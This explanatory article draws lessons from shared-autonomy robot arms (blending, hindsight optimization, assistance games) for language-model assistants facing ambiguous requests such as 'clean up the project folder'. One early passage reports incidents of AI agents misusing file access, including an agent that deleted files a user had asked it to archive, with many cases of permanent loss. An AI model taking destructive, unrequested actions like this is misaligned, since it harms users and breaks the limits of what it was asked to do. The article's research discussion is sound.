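# What shared-autonomy robots teach language-model assistants about ambiguous requests

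## Two versions of the same problem

In shared autonomy, a person and a program control a robot together, and the program must infer the person's goal. Engineers have built such systems since at least the early 2000s, many of them for teleoperation, in which a person steers a machine with a joystick or a similar device. Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude face a similar problem when a typed request has more than one possible meaning. The robot work is older and has well-developed mathematics. How much of it applies to text assistants depends first on whether the two problems have the same structure.

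### A robot arm and a joystick

A person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a table with a cup on the left and a bottle on the right. The joystick moves along two axes, but the arm has six or seven joints, and the hand has to arrive in the right place at an angle that allows a grip. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) call the unassisted arrangement, in which every input maps straight to a movement of the robot, direct teleoperation. It is tedious, because input devices are noisy and often control fewer degrees of freedom than the robot has, and it makes some goals impossible to achieve.

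A program could do much of this work. It can plan a path to the cup and turn the wrist in time. But its only input is the joystick signal, and early in the movement a push forward fits the cup and the bottle equally well, so it has to guess which one the person wants.

In the standard approach, predict-then-act, the program waits until one goal is likely enough, then helps with that goal only. Blending is a more gradual version of the same idea. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation* describes a robot that at every instant combines the user's input with its own prediction, using a weight between 0 and 1. At 0 the user steers alone, at 1 the robot does, and at 0.25 the user's input makes up three quarters of the movement. The rule that sets the weight is called the arbitration rule.

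Many systems tie that weight to confidence. With two goals, confidence can simply be the larger probability minus the smaller. A program that gives the cup and the bottle a probability of 0.5 each then has zero confidence and leaves control of the arm to the person. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes from a user study that arbitration should also depend on how much the robot can rely on the user, and even on who the user is.

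### "Clean up the project folder"

Suppose a user types "Clean up the project folder" to an assistant that can change files. The folder holds a few final documents and many old drafts. The user may want the assistant to delete the drafts or to move them into an archive. Each of these possible meanings is a reading of the request, and corresponds to the cup or the bottle in the robot example.

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the user wanting the drafts deleted and 0.3 to the user wanting them archived. Deletion is the better guess, but it isn't safe, because drafts deleted by mistake may be lost for good, while drafts archived by mistake only leave some clutter.

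Mistakes of the second sort do happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent deleted files that the user had explicitly asked it to archive, though this was a failure to follow a clear request rather than a misreading of an ambiguous one. Among the harmful cases where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved permanent loss, either partial or total. People post such reports because something has gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often agents destroy files in ordinary use, but it gives some indication of how serious their mistakes can be.

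### From behaviour to belief

An assistant's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible goals or readings. When the person does something, the assistant should update this belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each goal's old probability by the chance that a person with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

For the arm, suppose that people push the joystick with these probabilities:

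| | Left | Forward | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person wants the cup (on the left) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Person wants the bottle (on the right) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The program starts with a probability of 0.5 for each object, and the person pushes left. Multiplying by the probability of a left push under each goal gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the cup and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the bottle. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If each push depends only on the goal, a second left push raises the cup's probability to 0.9. A forward push would have changed nothing, because it is equally likely under both goals. The bottle's probability never drops to zero, because people who want the bottle sometimes push left by accident or to steer around something.

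A real system needs a source for the numbers in that table. Javdani and colleagues assume that the user is roughly minimising some cost, such as distance to the goal, and model the probability of a sequence of inputs as falling exponentially with its cost. The system can learn the cost from demonstrations. Their method counts only the user's inputs as evidence, not the arm's motion. Otherwise a robot that moved towards the cup on a weak guess would treat its own movement as evidence that the person wanted the cup, and would grow more confident as it moved.

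The same rule applies to messages. Suppose the user adds, "I may want to quote from the old versions later", and someone who wants an archive is seven times as likely to write this as someone who wants the drafts gone. Deletion then gets a weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and archiving gets 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 lowers the probability of deletion from 0.7 to 0.25.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply Bayes' rule to language-model assistants in this way, but nobody can list everything a person might mean by a sentence as they can list two objects on a table. Their assistant uses a language model to generate a small set of readings and score how well each fits the conversation so far, then uses the scores as weights. The resulting belief is rougher than the robot's. A reading that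 the model doesn't generate gets no weight, however plausible the user would find it.

### A hidden goal and a shared reward

An assistant that puts a probability of 0.7 on deletion still has to decide whether to delete, archive, ask, or start on something else. The usual mathematical tool for such choices is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of choosing actions in sequence when part of the situation is hidden. The decision-maker sees only clues to the hidden part, keeps a belief about it, and picks actions that do well on average under that belief, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones.

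In the POMDP of Javdani and colleagues, the arm's position is observable and only the user's goal is hidden. The robot infers the goal from the joystick inputs. Each action has a cost, and the designer can add a penalty for moving the arm differently from how the joystick input alone would move it. Finding the exact best action is generally intractable, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which chooses actions as if the goal would be revealed at the next step.

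An assistance game treats the person as a second player, whereas a POMDP treats them as part of the surroundings. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a reward function, which measures how good each outcome is, is drawn at random and shown only to the human. Both players know beforehand how likely each reward function was. At every step, both see the state of the world and act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The robot is therefore rewarded for achieving whatever the human values. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to help that person get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

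The second player matters because a person who knows that the robot is learning may act differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The person makes two items by hand, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that started with no idea of the person's taste would learn only that the person prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but a robot that recognizes this as a sign of near-indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50. Similarly, a user who adds half a sentence to a request makes a small extra effort so that the assistant will not misread it.

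Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best pair of strategies for such a game reduces to solving a POMDP, and that the robot can play its part knowing only the current state and its belief. In the folder example, the assistant could in principle discard the wording of earlier messages as long as its belief included what they revealed about the intended reading. The result describes the best the two players could do if they had coordinated their strategies perfectly in advance, which a stranger typing a request has not done.

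Put side by side, the two cases fill the same slots:

| | Robot arm | Folder request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden goal | Which object the person wants | Whether the drafts should go or move to an archive |
| Evidence | Joystick movements | The request, later messages, answers to questions |
| What the assistant can do | Move the arm | Change files, write a reply, ask a question |
| Shared reward | The hand reaches the right object at little cost | The folder ends up as the user wanted, with little trouble |

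The two problems are similar enough that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define a conversational assistance game along these lines. Its state includes the conversation as well as the outside world, and its reward falls when the user has to read a question, write an answer or put up with a wrong action. Meanwhile, robotics has begun to make more use of language. *Assistron* (2026) describes a shared-autonomy system that steers a pretrained robot-control model with the user's explicit commands, and cites other recent systems in which people state their intent in ordinary words.

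The comparison is weakest in the reward row. In the game, the assistant tries to achieve what the user actually wants, whereas developers usually train language models on human ratings of their responses. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters can be fooled, and that training for highly rated single responses discourages a model from asking questions or hedging. An assistance game is therefore better understood as a standard for good help than as a description of any product. The standard is also hard to meet. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a Minecraft construction game with more than 10^400 possible goals, where earlier work had managed fewer than 20, but they needed a learned approximation. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), exact planning over beliefs is still too slow to use while a person waits.

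### Completion, chat and agents

"Language-model assistant" covers three rather different tools, and the folder request plays out differently in each.

Inline code completion suggests the rest of a line, or a whole function, while a programmer types. The programmer can accept the suggestion, change it or keep typing. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) starts its timeline of these tools with Deep TabNine in July 2019, followed by GitHub Copilot in June 2021. If someone writing a clean-up script types the command for moving files, the tool might suggest the name of an archive folder. It cannot ask what the script is for, but each keystroke gives it new evidence of what the programmer wants, so it is the closest of the three to the joystick.

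Chat assistants, which became widespread with ChatGPT in November 2022, exchange whole messages. If asked to clean up a folder it cannot access, a chat assistant can only explain how or write a script, and the user decides whether to run it. People tend to reveal what they want over several messages. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that developers had sent to assistants inside their code editors, and found that developers mostly refined the output step by step instead of specifying the complete task at the start. Many of those assistants could also edit files and run commands, so they overlap with the next kind of assistant.

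An agentic assistant is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, often for many steps without user input. It would delete or move the drafts itself. Early attempts in 2023, such as AutoGPT, were built to work this way, but the models weren't capable enough. The best model at the time resolved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) gave 20 regular Copilot users similar tasks with Copilot and with an agent called OpenHands. With the agent, task correctness was 35% higher on average and users spent about half as much time, although they wanted a better understanding of what the agent had done. Usage has also shifted toward agents. InfoQ (2026) reports that in the code editor Cursor, users of tab completion outnumbered users of agents by 2.5 to 1 as recently as March 2025; a year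 later, the company rebuilt its interface around managing several agents at once.

The time an agent spends working on one instruction varies widely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn of the coding agent Claude Code, from starting work to stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure three months earlier.

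### Three findings to test

Robotics offers three findings that a designer of any of these tools might want to borrow.

- **Help can begin before the robot knows the goal.** If the cup and the bottle both stand at the far end of the table, moving the hand forward is useful whichever one the person wants.
- **Asking has a cost.** Javdani and colleagues expected users to find it frustrating if the robot treated them as an oracle to consult, and chose a method that never acts just to gather information.
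- **Users value control even when it slows them down.** In the same researchers' user study, people finished faster and with less input under the new method, yet tended to prefer the simpler blending method, citing a trade-off between speed and control.

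## How a robot helps before it knows the goal

A robot that waits until it is sure of the goal may spend much of the task waiting. Javdani's doctoral thesis, *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, starts from the observation that "we can often gain utility while uncertain". For example, a driver who knows only that the passenger wants one of two neighbouring towns can get on the motorway that leads to both.

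Hindsight optimization turns this observation into a rule for moving a robot arm. It is easiest to judge by comparing it with blending, the method it was meant to improve on.

### What blending does while the robot is unsure

Blending computes the robot's movement as (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the user's input, P is the robot's own movement for the likeliest goal and α is the arbitration weight. The designer has to decide how α grows with confidence and how to measure confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* defines confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cut-off. If D were 20 cm, confidence would be 0 at 30 cm from the object, 0.5 at 10 cm and 1 at the object itself. Such a robot gives no help during the first part of the movement, however clearly the user is steering.

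Their 2012 study compared two versions. In the timid one, the robot's share of control grows with its confidence but levels off before the robot takes over. In the aggressive one, the robot takes over as soon as its confidence passes a minimum. Eight students used both versions to make a robot called HERB grasp the farther of two objects, steering it with their own arm movements. In half of the tasks the robot headed for the right object, and in the other half it headed for whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one.

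A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds in a study where the average task took about 28 seconds. The timid version did significantly better when the prediction was wrong. But when the task was hard and the prediction was right, every participant was faster with the aggressive version and preferred it. So when a robot helps with one predicted goal, adjusting α trades the risk of withholding useful help against the risk of pushing people towards the wrong object.

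### Choosing one action for several goals

Hindsight optimization changes what the robot helps with. It starts with a cost-to-go for every goal, which is the total cost still to come if the robot takes a certain action now and then acts as well as possible for that goal. Javdani and colleagues write this as Q_g(x, a, u), where g is the goal, x the arm's position, a the robot's action and u the user's current input. The robot then weights each cost by b(g), its belief that g is the right goal, and adds them up:

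Q(b, a, u) = Σ_g b(g) · Q_g(x, a, u)

It takes the action with the lowest total.

Two cups are on a table, one ahead to the left and the other ahead to the right. The costs below are invented, and you can think of them as seconds.

| Robot's first move | Person wants the left cup | Person wants the right cup | Expected cost at 0.5 for the left cup | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
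| Forward | 6 | 6 | **6** | **6** | 6 |
| Left | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6.6 | **5.4** |
| Right | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

At even odds, moving forward has an expected cost of 6, compared with 7 for moving left or right. If p is the probability that the goal is the left cup, moving left has an expected cost of 5p + 9(1 − p), or 9 − 4p, which is below 6 only when p is above 0.75. By symmetry, moving right is better than moving forward only when p is below 0.25. Between those two values, the robot should move forward.

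Moving forward is never the best move for a robot that knows the goal, because it costs 6 and turning towards the correct cup at once costs 5. A program that plans for one goal at a time would therefore never choose it, whichever goal it picked. At a probability of 0.6, a predict-then-act robot with a threshold of 0.8 does nothing, and a bolder one that follows its best guess turns left at an expected cost of 6.6. Hindsight optimization moves forward, at a cost of 6.

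In the earlier cup-and-bottle example, one push to the left brought the belief to 0.75, where moving left and moving forward are equally good here. A second push would bring it to 0.9, and the robot would turn left.

In practice, the penalty for departing from the joystick command would break that tie. Javdani and colleagues set it to the square of the difference. If the user has just pushed left, going forward incurs the penalty and going left doesn't. The arm also chooses from a continuous range of velocities, not from three moves, so the program follows the slope of the expected cost. The resulting motion is the user's command plus a push from the robot towards lower expected cost.

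Two further choices keep the calculation fast enough for joystick control. First, the program calculates the future cost as if the user will let go and the robot will finish alone. This assumption is false, but with it the program needs no model of how the user will behave later, and errors in such a model can't make the assistance worse. Second, because a person who wants a ball rarely cares which of its many possible grips the hand uses, the program computes a cost for each grip and takes the lowest as the cost of the goal. Javdani and colleagues prove that this shortcut gives the exact value when the arm moves predictably. The program can then rule out bad grips without guessing which good one the user has in mind.

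### When no action helps both goals

When the hand is directly between the two cups, every centimetre it moves to the left brings it closer to one cup and the same distance farther from the other. If both cups are equally likely to be the goal, the two effects cancel, so the robot adds nothing and the user steers alone. If the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the robot pushes towards the likelier cup at half strength, and at 0.9 and 0.1 it pushes at 0.8 of full strength.

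These numbers equal the simple two-goal measure of confidence, so in this position hindsight optimization behaves like blending. In plots by Javdani and colleagues, assistance rises in a straight line from zero as confidence grows when the hand is between two goals, but when the hand is farther back, the robot makes progress even at zero confidence.

How much the robot can help before it knows which cup the user wants depends on the angle between each cup and straight ahead. If both cups are equally likely and pull the hand with the same strength, their sideways pulls cancel and only the forward pull remains. That leaves 87% of the full pull when the cups lie 30 degrees to either side, half at 60 degrees, and none at 90 degrees. The angle widens as the hand approaches, so the robot can help a lot early in the movement and less and less later on, until the user shows which cup to take.

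### Why the robot never acts just to find out

In the two-cup example, knowing the goal would cut the expected cost from 6 to 5, so information about the goal is valuable. But the hindsight approximation is based on the assumption that this information is about to arrive whatever the robot does, so no action gets credit for producing it, and a question would score the same as an idle pause of the same length.

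The approximation does not plan to gather information, which would be a serious defect for many problems. Javdani and colleagues accept this because they assume that the user supplies input at all times, so the robot learns about the goal anyway. They also cite work in other areas where, under similar conditions, the approximation performed about as well as methods that do plan to gather information. It also takes little computation, so the arm can respond quickly to the joystick. Other roboticists have built robots that ask, but the gain may be small for an arm that the user is constantly steering.

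When the user does stop, the assumption is wrong but does no harm here. In one of the illustrations by Javdani and colleagues, the arm gets no input and moves by itself to the position with the lowest expected cost, while the goal probabilities stay the same. It can continue easily from there, and the user can resume steering at any moment. This depends more on the physical situation than on the mathematics, because moving a robot's hand to the middle of a table doesn't commit the robot or the user to a goal.

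### Grasping: faster, but less in control

Javdani and colleagues tested the method with ten people, nine of them men, who all had experience with robotics but had never used this system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood in front of a robot arm. One joystick moved the hand horizontally, another changed its height, and a button closed it. After some practice with both methods, everyone picked up each object once with hindsight optimization and once with blending. Half started with hindsight optimization and half with blending, and nobody was told how either worked.

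The blending method came from Dragan and Srinivasa's formalism and used the distance-based measure of confidence, so it gave no help at the starting position, while hindsight optimization moved the arm immediately. Both methods used the same program to predict goals. The experiment is a good test of early help against late help, but a blending system that measured confidence by the goal probabilities might have come closer to hindsight optimization's results.

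Hindsight optimization was significantly faster than blending (p = 0.006) and needed significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). The advantage was larger in the trials that took longest with blending. Each method had only two failures, and participants repeated those trials, so failures don't explain the difference.

The researchers had expected people to prefer the faster system. On a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), with 4 as neutral, the average preference was 2.90. Participants also rated whether they would like to use each system, giving blending 4.90 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.10. Neither result was statistically significant, but ten participants were too few to show whether people preferred either system. The average preference was about 0.6 standard deviations from neutral, and a study would need a little over 20 participants for a good chance of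 detecting an effect of that size.

Participants knew they had been faster. They also reported feeling more in control with blending, though their ratings of the two systems were closer on whether the robot did what they wanted. So at least some people got the movement they wanted but disliked not making it themselves. One of them had become a little quicker with practice but complained that the system seemed to have a mind of its own. Later researchers study this loss of control as a reduced sense of agency.

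The recorded movements show two different ways of using the same assistance. One participant who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and corrected it only to select an object. In all three trials, this person gave no input along one horizontal axis, because all the objects lay the same way along it and the robot was already moving that way, as it does when it moves forward in the two-cup example.

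People who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the robot's movements. For one of them, the researchers calculated what the robot would have done had it known the goal from the start, and found that the user's input would sometimes have opposed that too. In those moments, the robot was optimizing for a different way of reaching the object than this person wanted, so a better estimate of the goal wouldn't have resolved the conflict.

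Both patterns also conflict with the model of the user, which assumes that people steer as if no assistance existed. Someone who has learned to let the robot drive gives fewer and smaller inputs than the model predicts. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, and suggest treating the person and the robot as players in a game, as assistance games do. Some participants thought they would come to like the method more with practice, but three recorded grasps per system gave them little time for that.

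### Feeding and gift-wrapping

In follow-up work published in 2018, the group tried the method on two more tasks. In the first, people steered a robot arm towards bites of food on a plate, and the analysis covered 22 participants. The bites lay close together, which made it hard to tell early on which one a person was aiming for. Blending gave no help 69% of the time because its prediction was too uncertain, so its users were in effect steering the arm alone. This time, people ranked hindsight optimization above blending.

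Task difficulty is a plausible reason for the change in preference. In the study with HERB, opinions split on easy tasks even when the robot's prediction was right, and some people accepted a slightly longer time to feel more in control. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, everyone wanted more help. Grasping a canteen is fairly easy without assistance, while lining up with a small piece of food using a joystick is tedious, so people gain more there by giving up some control. But the grasping and feeding studies differed in many other ways, including the participants, and neither varied difficulty by itself, so their results fit this explanation but don't test it.

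The same idea applies when a person and a robot work side by side. In a gift-wrapping task, each had a job to do on the same set of boxes, but they couldn't both work on one box at once, so the robot had to choose a box that the person was unlikely to reach for. Suppose the person will reach for one of three boxes, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A robot that predicts a single goal, say the first box, avoids that box but may well choose the second, with a 45% risk of getting in the way. A robot that considers all three probabilities chooses the third box, where the risk is only 10%.

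In this study of 28 people, the new method led to less idling and less time in collision than predict-then-act, but the results for total time were mixed, which makes the benefit weaker than it may seem. Fewer interruptions are pleasant and probably safer, but if people don't finish the boxes sooner, the robot has improved their experience of the work more than their output.

All three samples were small, and the participants were mostly able-bodied. That matters most for feeding, because the people a feeding robot would help can't easily feed themselves. They may find a joystick more tiring than the participants did and so value the saved input more, or they may care more about control over one of the few things they can still do for themselves. The experiments don't show which is true. The finding that early help saves effort is better supported, since it appeared in both steering tasks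 and follows directly from how the method works.

### How the method gets stuck

User studies cover only a few arrangements of objects. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, searched for failures by computer instead. Their program placed two or three bottles on a simulated table and generated a user who steered towards one of them with varying amounts of error. For each combination of error and distance between the bottles, it kept the scenario in which the robot took longest, then slightly changed the saved scenarios to find worse ones. Each search tried 10,000 scenarios.

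They chose hindsight optimization because it had performed robustly in their experience. Some failures were unsurprising, such as when a user steered badly between two close bottles and got the wrong one. But the robot also failed with a nearly perfect user when one bottle stood closely behind the other. The hand reached the near bottle on its way to the far one and stayed there while the simulated user kept steering towards the far one.

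The cause was how the cost function treated distance. In the grasping study and in the public code, each moment has the same cost while the hand is far from an object, but within a certain distance the cost falls as the hand gets closer. This helps with the final alignment, but it also lowers the cost for whichever object the hand happens to be near, so the belief shifts towards that object. Counting only the user's inputs as evidence doesn't prevent this, because the program interprets each input based on where the hand is.

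Once the robot was confident, its push towards the near bottle cancelled the simulated user's gentle push away. A user who pushed as hard as possible could still overcome the robot. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis removed the part of the cost that shrinks near an object, the robot reached the right bottle. They suggest basing the distance at which the cost starts to shrink on how far apart the objects are, or allowing for users who change their minds. They also reproduced some of the failures with a real robot arm and joystick.

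Blending failed differently, by causing collisions. If the user steers around the left side of an obstacle and the robot plans to go around the right, each path is safe, but their average goes through the middle. Hindsight optimization avoided these collisions because, in that test, it used the joystick only as evidence and let the robot's own plan determine the motion. Hedging therefore means choosing a move that is good for both goals, like the forward move in the two-cup example, rather than averaging two good plans, which may produce a move that is bad for both.

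### Later systems

Researchers have since tried to have robots learn from experience how to respond to an uncertain goal. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train a network to set the blending weight using the probabilities of all the goals. They argue that this works better than choosing the weight for the most likely goal, and that the advantage grows with the square of the differences between the best weights for each goal.

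Their example of a large water glass and a small pill bottle shows why. Suppose the glass needs a weight of 0.2 and the bottle, which requires more precision, needs 0.8. If the bottle is the goal with probability 0.6, a robot that follows its best guess uses 0.8. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best weight is the probability-weighted average, 0.56, which reduces the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.086. When both objects need the same weight, the two approaches do equally well. Farhadi and colleagues report that when the goal was highly uncertain, completion times were 23% better than those of methods that predict first and then assist.

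They also derive that the best level of assistance falls as the goal becomes less certain, which seems to contradict the two-cup example. The proof assumes that assistance becomes more valuable as the robot's belief concentrates on one goal. That is reasonable when the hand is between two objects. But when both objects lie in roughly the same direction, forward assistance is valuable from the beginning, and a robot that reduced it because of uncertainty would give up the early help that made hindsight optimization faster.

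Predict-then-act is also still in use. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose goals as the scene changes, so that once the user has opened an oven, putting food in it becomes a possible goal. The user's joystick movements update the probability of each goal as usual. But the robot helps with only one goal, and only when that goal's probability exceeds 0.8. Even then, its share of the movement is 0.1, so the user can always override it. If the user's input fits none of the proposed goals, the robot returns full control to the user.

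Twelve people tried it on tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without any help. Success rates and completion times were similar to those for unassisted steering, but people spent less of the time using the joystick. They were less happy with a system that carried out a whole action by itself once the user had confirmed the goal, and said that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". A wrong guess does little harm when the robot helps only lightly, as the timid version of HERB also showed.

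This robot would need more than a new decision rule to use hindsight optimization. Fu and colleagues' program works out what the robot should do for each proposed goal, but it doesn't score the other actions under that goal. Without those scores, it can't determine that moving forward is good enough for both cups. Javdani and colleagues could calculate the scores because their goals were a few objects at known positions, and the scores depended mainly on distance.

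## Which robot assumptions fail for chat and agents

Hindsight optimization works well for a robot arm partly because the user holds a joystick throughout, there are only a few objects on the table, and a wrong move takes the arm only a few centimetres off course. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) explicitly assume that the user gives input at all times, has one fixed goal, and acts as if the robot weren't helping. Other conditions, such as the small number of objects and the small errors, come from the task itself.

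Language-model assistants meet these conditions to very different degrees. Most of the verdicts below follow from how the tools work, not from experiments.

| Assumption | Inline completion | Chat | Agentic assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user keeps supplying evidence | Yes, with every keystroke | Only between replies | Rarely during a task |
| Each step is small and easy to reverse | Yes | Yes, until the user acts on the reply | Depends on the action |
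| The user sees progress as it happens | Yes | Mostly, but long replies take time to read | Only if the user is watching |
| The possible goals are few and known | No, though the surrounding code narrows them down | No | No |
| The goal is fixed and already formed | Usually, for a single line | Often not | Often not |
| The user doesn't adapt to the assistant | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### When the user stops giving evidence

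The robot program in the joystick experiments could update its belief and its movement 50 times a second. Code completion also receives frequent evidence, from each keystroke and from the programmer's response to each suggestion. Javdani and colleagues mention an older model that closely fits code completion. In that model, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) studied an assistant that suggests actions for the user to accept or reject. Finding the best suggestions is computationally hard even in this simple setting, but a greedy rule is worse than the best one by only a limited amount.

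A chat assistant gets one message and then writes a whole reply without learning anything more. This matters little if the reply is short, but an agent may work for much longer. In the 45 seconds of a median Claude Code turn, the robot program could update its belief 2,250 times, while the agent may hear nothing from the user.

The amount of work that fits into such a gap is growing quickly. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures it with a time horizon. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025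 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The twenty-seven-hour figure describes the size of the task, not how long the agent runs. A user can now give an agent more than three working days' worth of work in one message, and a misreading at the start can affect all of it. The short median turn suggests that most people still hand over much less.

The horizon probably overstates what agents can do with a vague request, because a task with a checkable answer has to specify what counts as correct. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. In a separate, more open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

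Silence is also hard to interpret. When an agent lists the drafts it is about to delete and the user doesn't object, their silence is some evidence that they want the drafts deleted if they are watching, but none if they have gone to lunch. An agent that can't tell whether the user is watching should leave its belief about what the user wants unchanged, as the robot program does when nobody touches the joystick.

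### Two cups and a silent user

The two-cup example shows how much depends on the user's input. Each cup has a 0.5 probability of being the goal. Going straight to the correct cup costs 5, and moving forward first costs 6 whichever cup is correct. Turning towards the wrong cup costs 9 in the original example, because the calculation assumes the robot learns the goal right after its first move.

Now suppose the user says nothing more unless the robot asks. A question adds 2, and a wrong guess adds 8 because the robot discovers the mistake only at the end.

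| Plan | Cost if the robot never has to guess, or guesses right | Cost if it guesses wrong | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask, then go to the correct cup | 7 | – | **7** |
| Move forward, then ask | 8 | – | 8 |
| Pick a cup at once | 5 | 13 | 9 |
| Move forward, then pick a cup | 6 | 14 | 10 |

The best plan is to ask first, which scores 7, where lower is better. The best plan without asking scores 9. But hindsight optimization scores moving forward at 6, because it still assumes that the goal will become clear after that move. It scores asking at 7, the total for the question and the direct route, so it selects moving forward.

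No plan can achieve that 6 if the user gives no input. Javdani and colleagues note that the hindsight estimate is a lower bound on the true cost, since it assumes the best case for the robot's uncertainty. That assumption is close to what happens when the user has a joystick. Without one, the robot moves forward until the pulls toward the two cups cancel, then stops and waits indefinitely for input.

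Whether the robot should move forward or ask first depends on how likely the user is to reveal the goal unprompted. Let q be the probability that they do so while the robot moves forward, and suppose the robot asks if they don't. The penalty for moving forward is then 6 with probability q and 8 otherwise, or 8 − 2q on average. This is less than the penalty of 7 for asking first only if q is above one half. q is close to 1 for someone steering with a joystick, but close to 0 for someone who has typed an instruction and switched to another window.

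### What a wrong guess costs

In the example, a wrong turn adds 4 if the robot learns about it immediately and 8 if it learns only at the end. The difference depends on the table's assumptions that steps are easy to reverse and that the user sees them happen.

Both assumptions hold for code completion, because the suggestion appears in front of the programmer, who can dismiss it by typing something else. A chat reply changes nothing outside the conversation, so a wrong guess mostly wastes reading time. But if the reply is a clean-up script, the user may discover only after running it that the assistant misread the request.

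Agents' actions vary more in how easily they can be undone. Moving drafts into an archive is easy to undo, deleting them may not be, and nobody can unsend an email. A reversible step can also become hard to undo once other steps depend on it. If an agent renames a folder and then edits thirty files to match, undoing the rename means finding all thirty edits. A log of the agent's actions would help only if someone read it.

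The assistant needs to be surer of its guess when discovering a mistake late carries a larger penalty. If the more likely cup has probability p, going straight to it has an average penalty of 5 + 8(1 − p), which is lower than the penalty for asking only if p is above 0.75. If a wrong guess added 100 instead of 8, as permanently losing a draft might, p would have to be above 0.98.

### Goals that nobody can list

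All of these calculations start from a list of goals. The arm's program had one because the researchers had put the objects on the table. Even in robotics, a list is a simplification. Javdani and colleagues note that goals often form a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite of food to cut.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for assisted teleoperation that generates its own list of possible actions. The system is built around a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model uses the robot's camera image to propose pairs of a skill and an object, such as pouring into the pan or going to the door. It leaves out pairs that make no sense at the moment, such as putting something down when the gripper is empty.

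While the user steers, a second model compares these candidates with recent images and positions of the robot and picks the most likely one. Casper runs this step several times in parallel and announces its suggestion aloud only if enough of the answers agree. If the user confirms by pressing a key, the robot carries out the skill by itself, then hands control back.

The model's general knowledge helps most when the closest object is not the one the person intends. Suppose someone moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, and the laptop is closer. A program that relies on distance would choose the laptop, although the person almost certainly means the pot. In tests on recorded movements, the older methods made mistakes of this kind, such as pouring pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it.

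Thirteen people used Casper for three multi-step tasks and succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 76.4% when they steered without help. With two older methods, success fell to 40.3% (distance-based) and 45.0% (Bayesian inference), so assistance with poor guesses was much worse than none. The older methods could only handle grasping, so Liu and colleagues gave them an advantage by letting Casper choose the skill for them.

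Casper is still a predict-then-act system. It measures confidence by whether several runs of the same model agree, but they can agree because the user's goal is obvious or because the model makes the same mistake each time. The confirmation key protects the user from a repeated mistake but also interrupts them.

### Simulating what the user might have meant

A text assistant can't look at a table to see the options, but it can generate possible readings of a request. Intent-Sim, the method in Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2025), does this by simulating a short conversation. A language model writes the clarifying question it would ask, then generates ten answers a user might give. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the answers is used as the probability of that reading.

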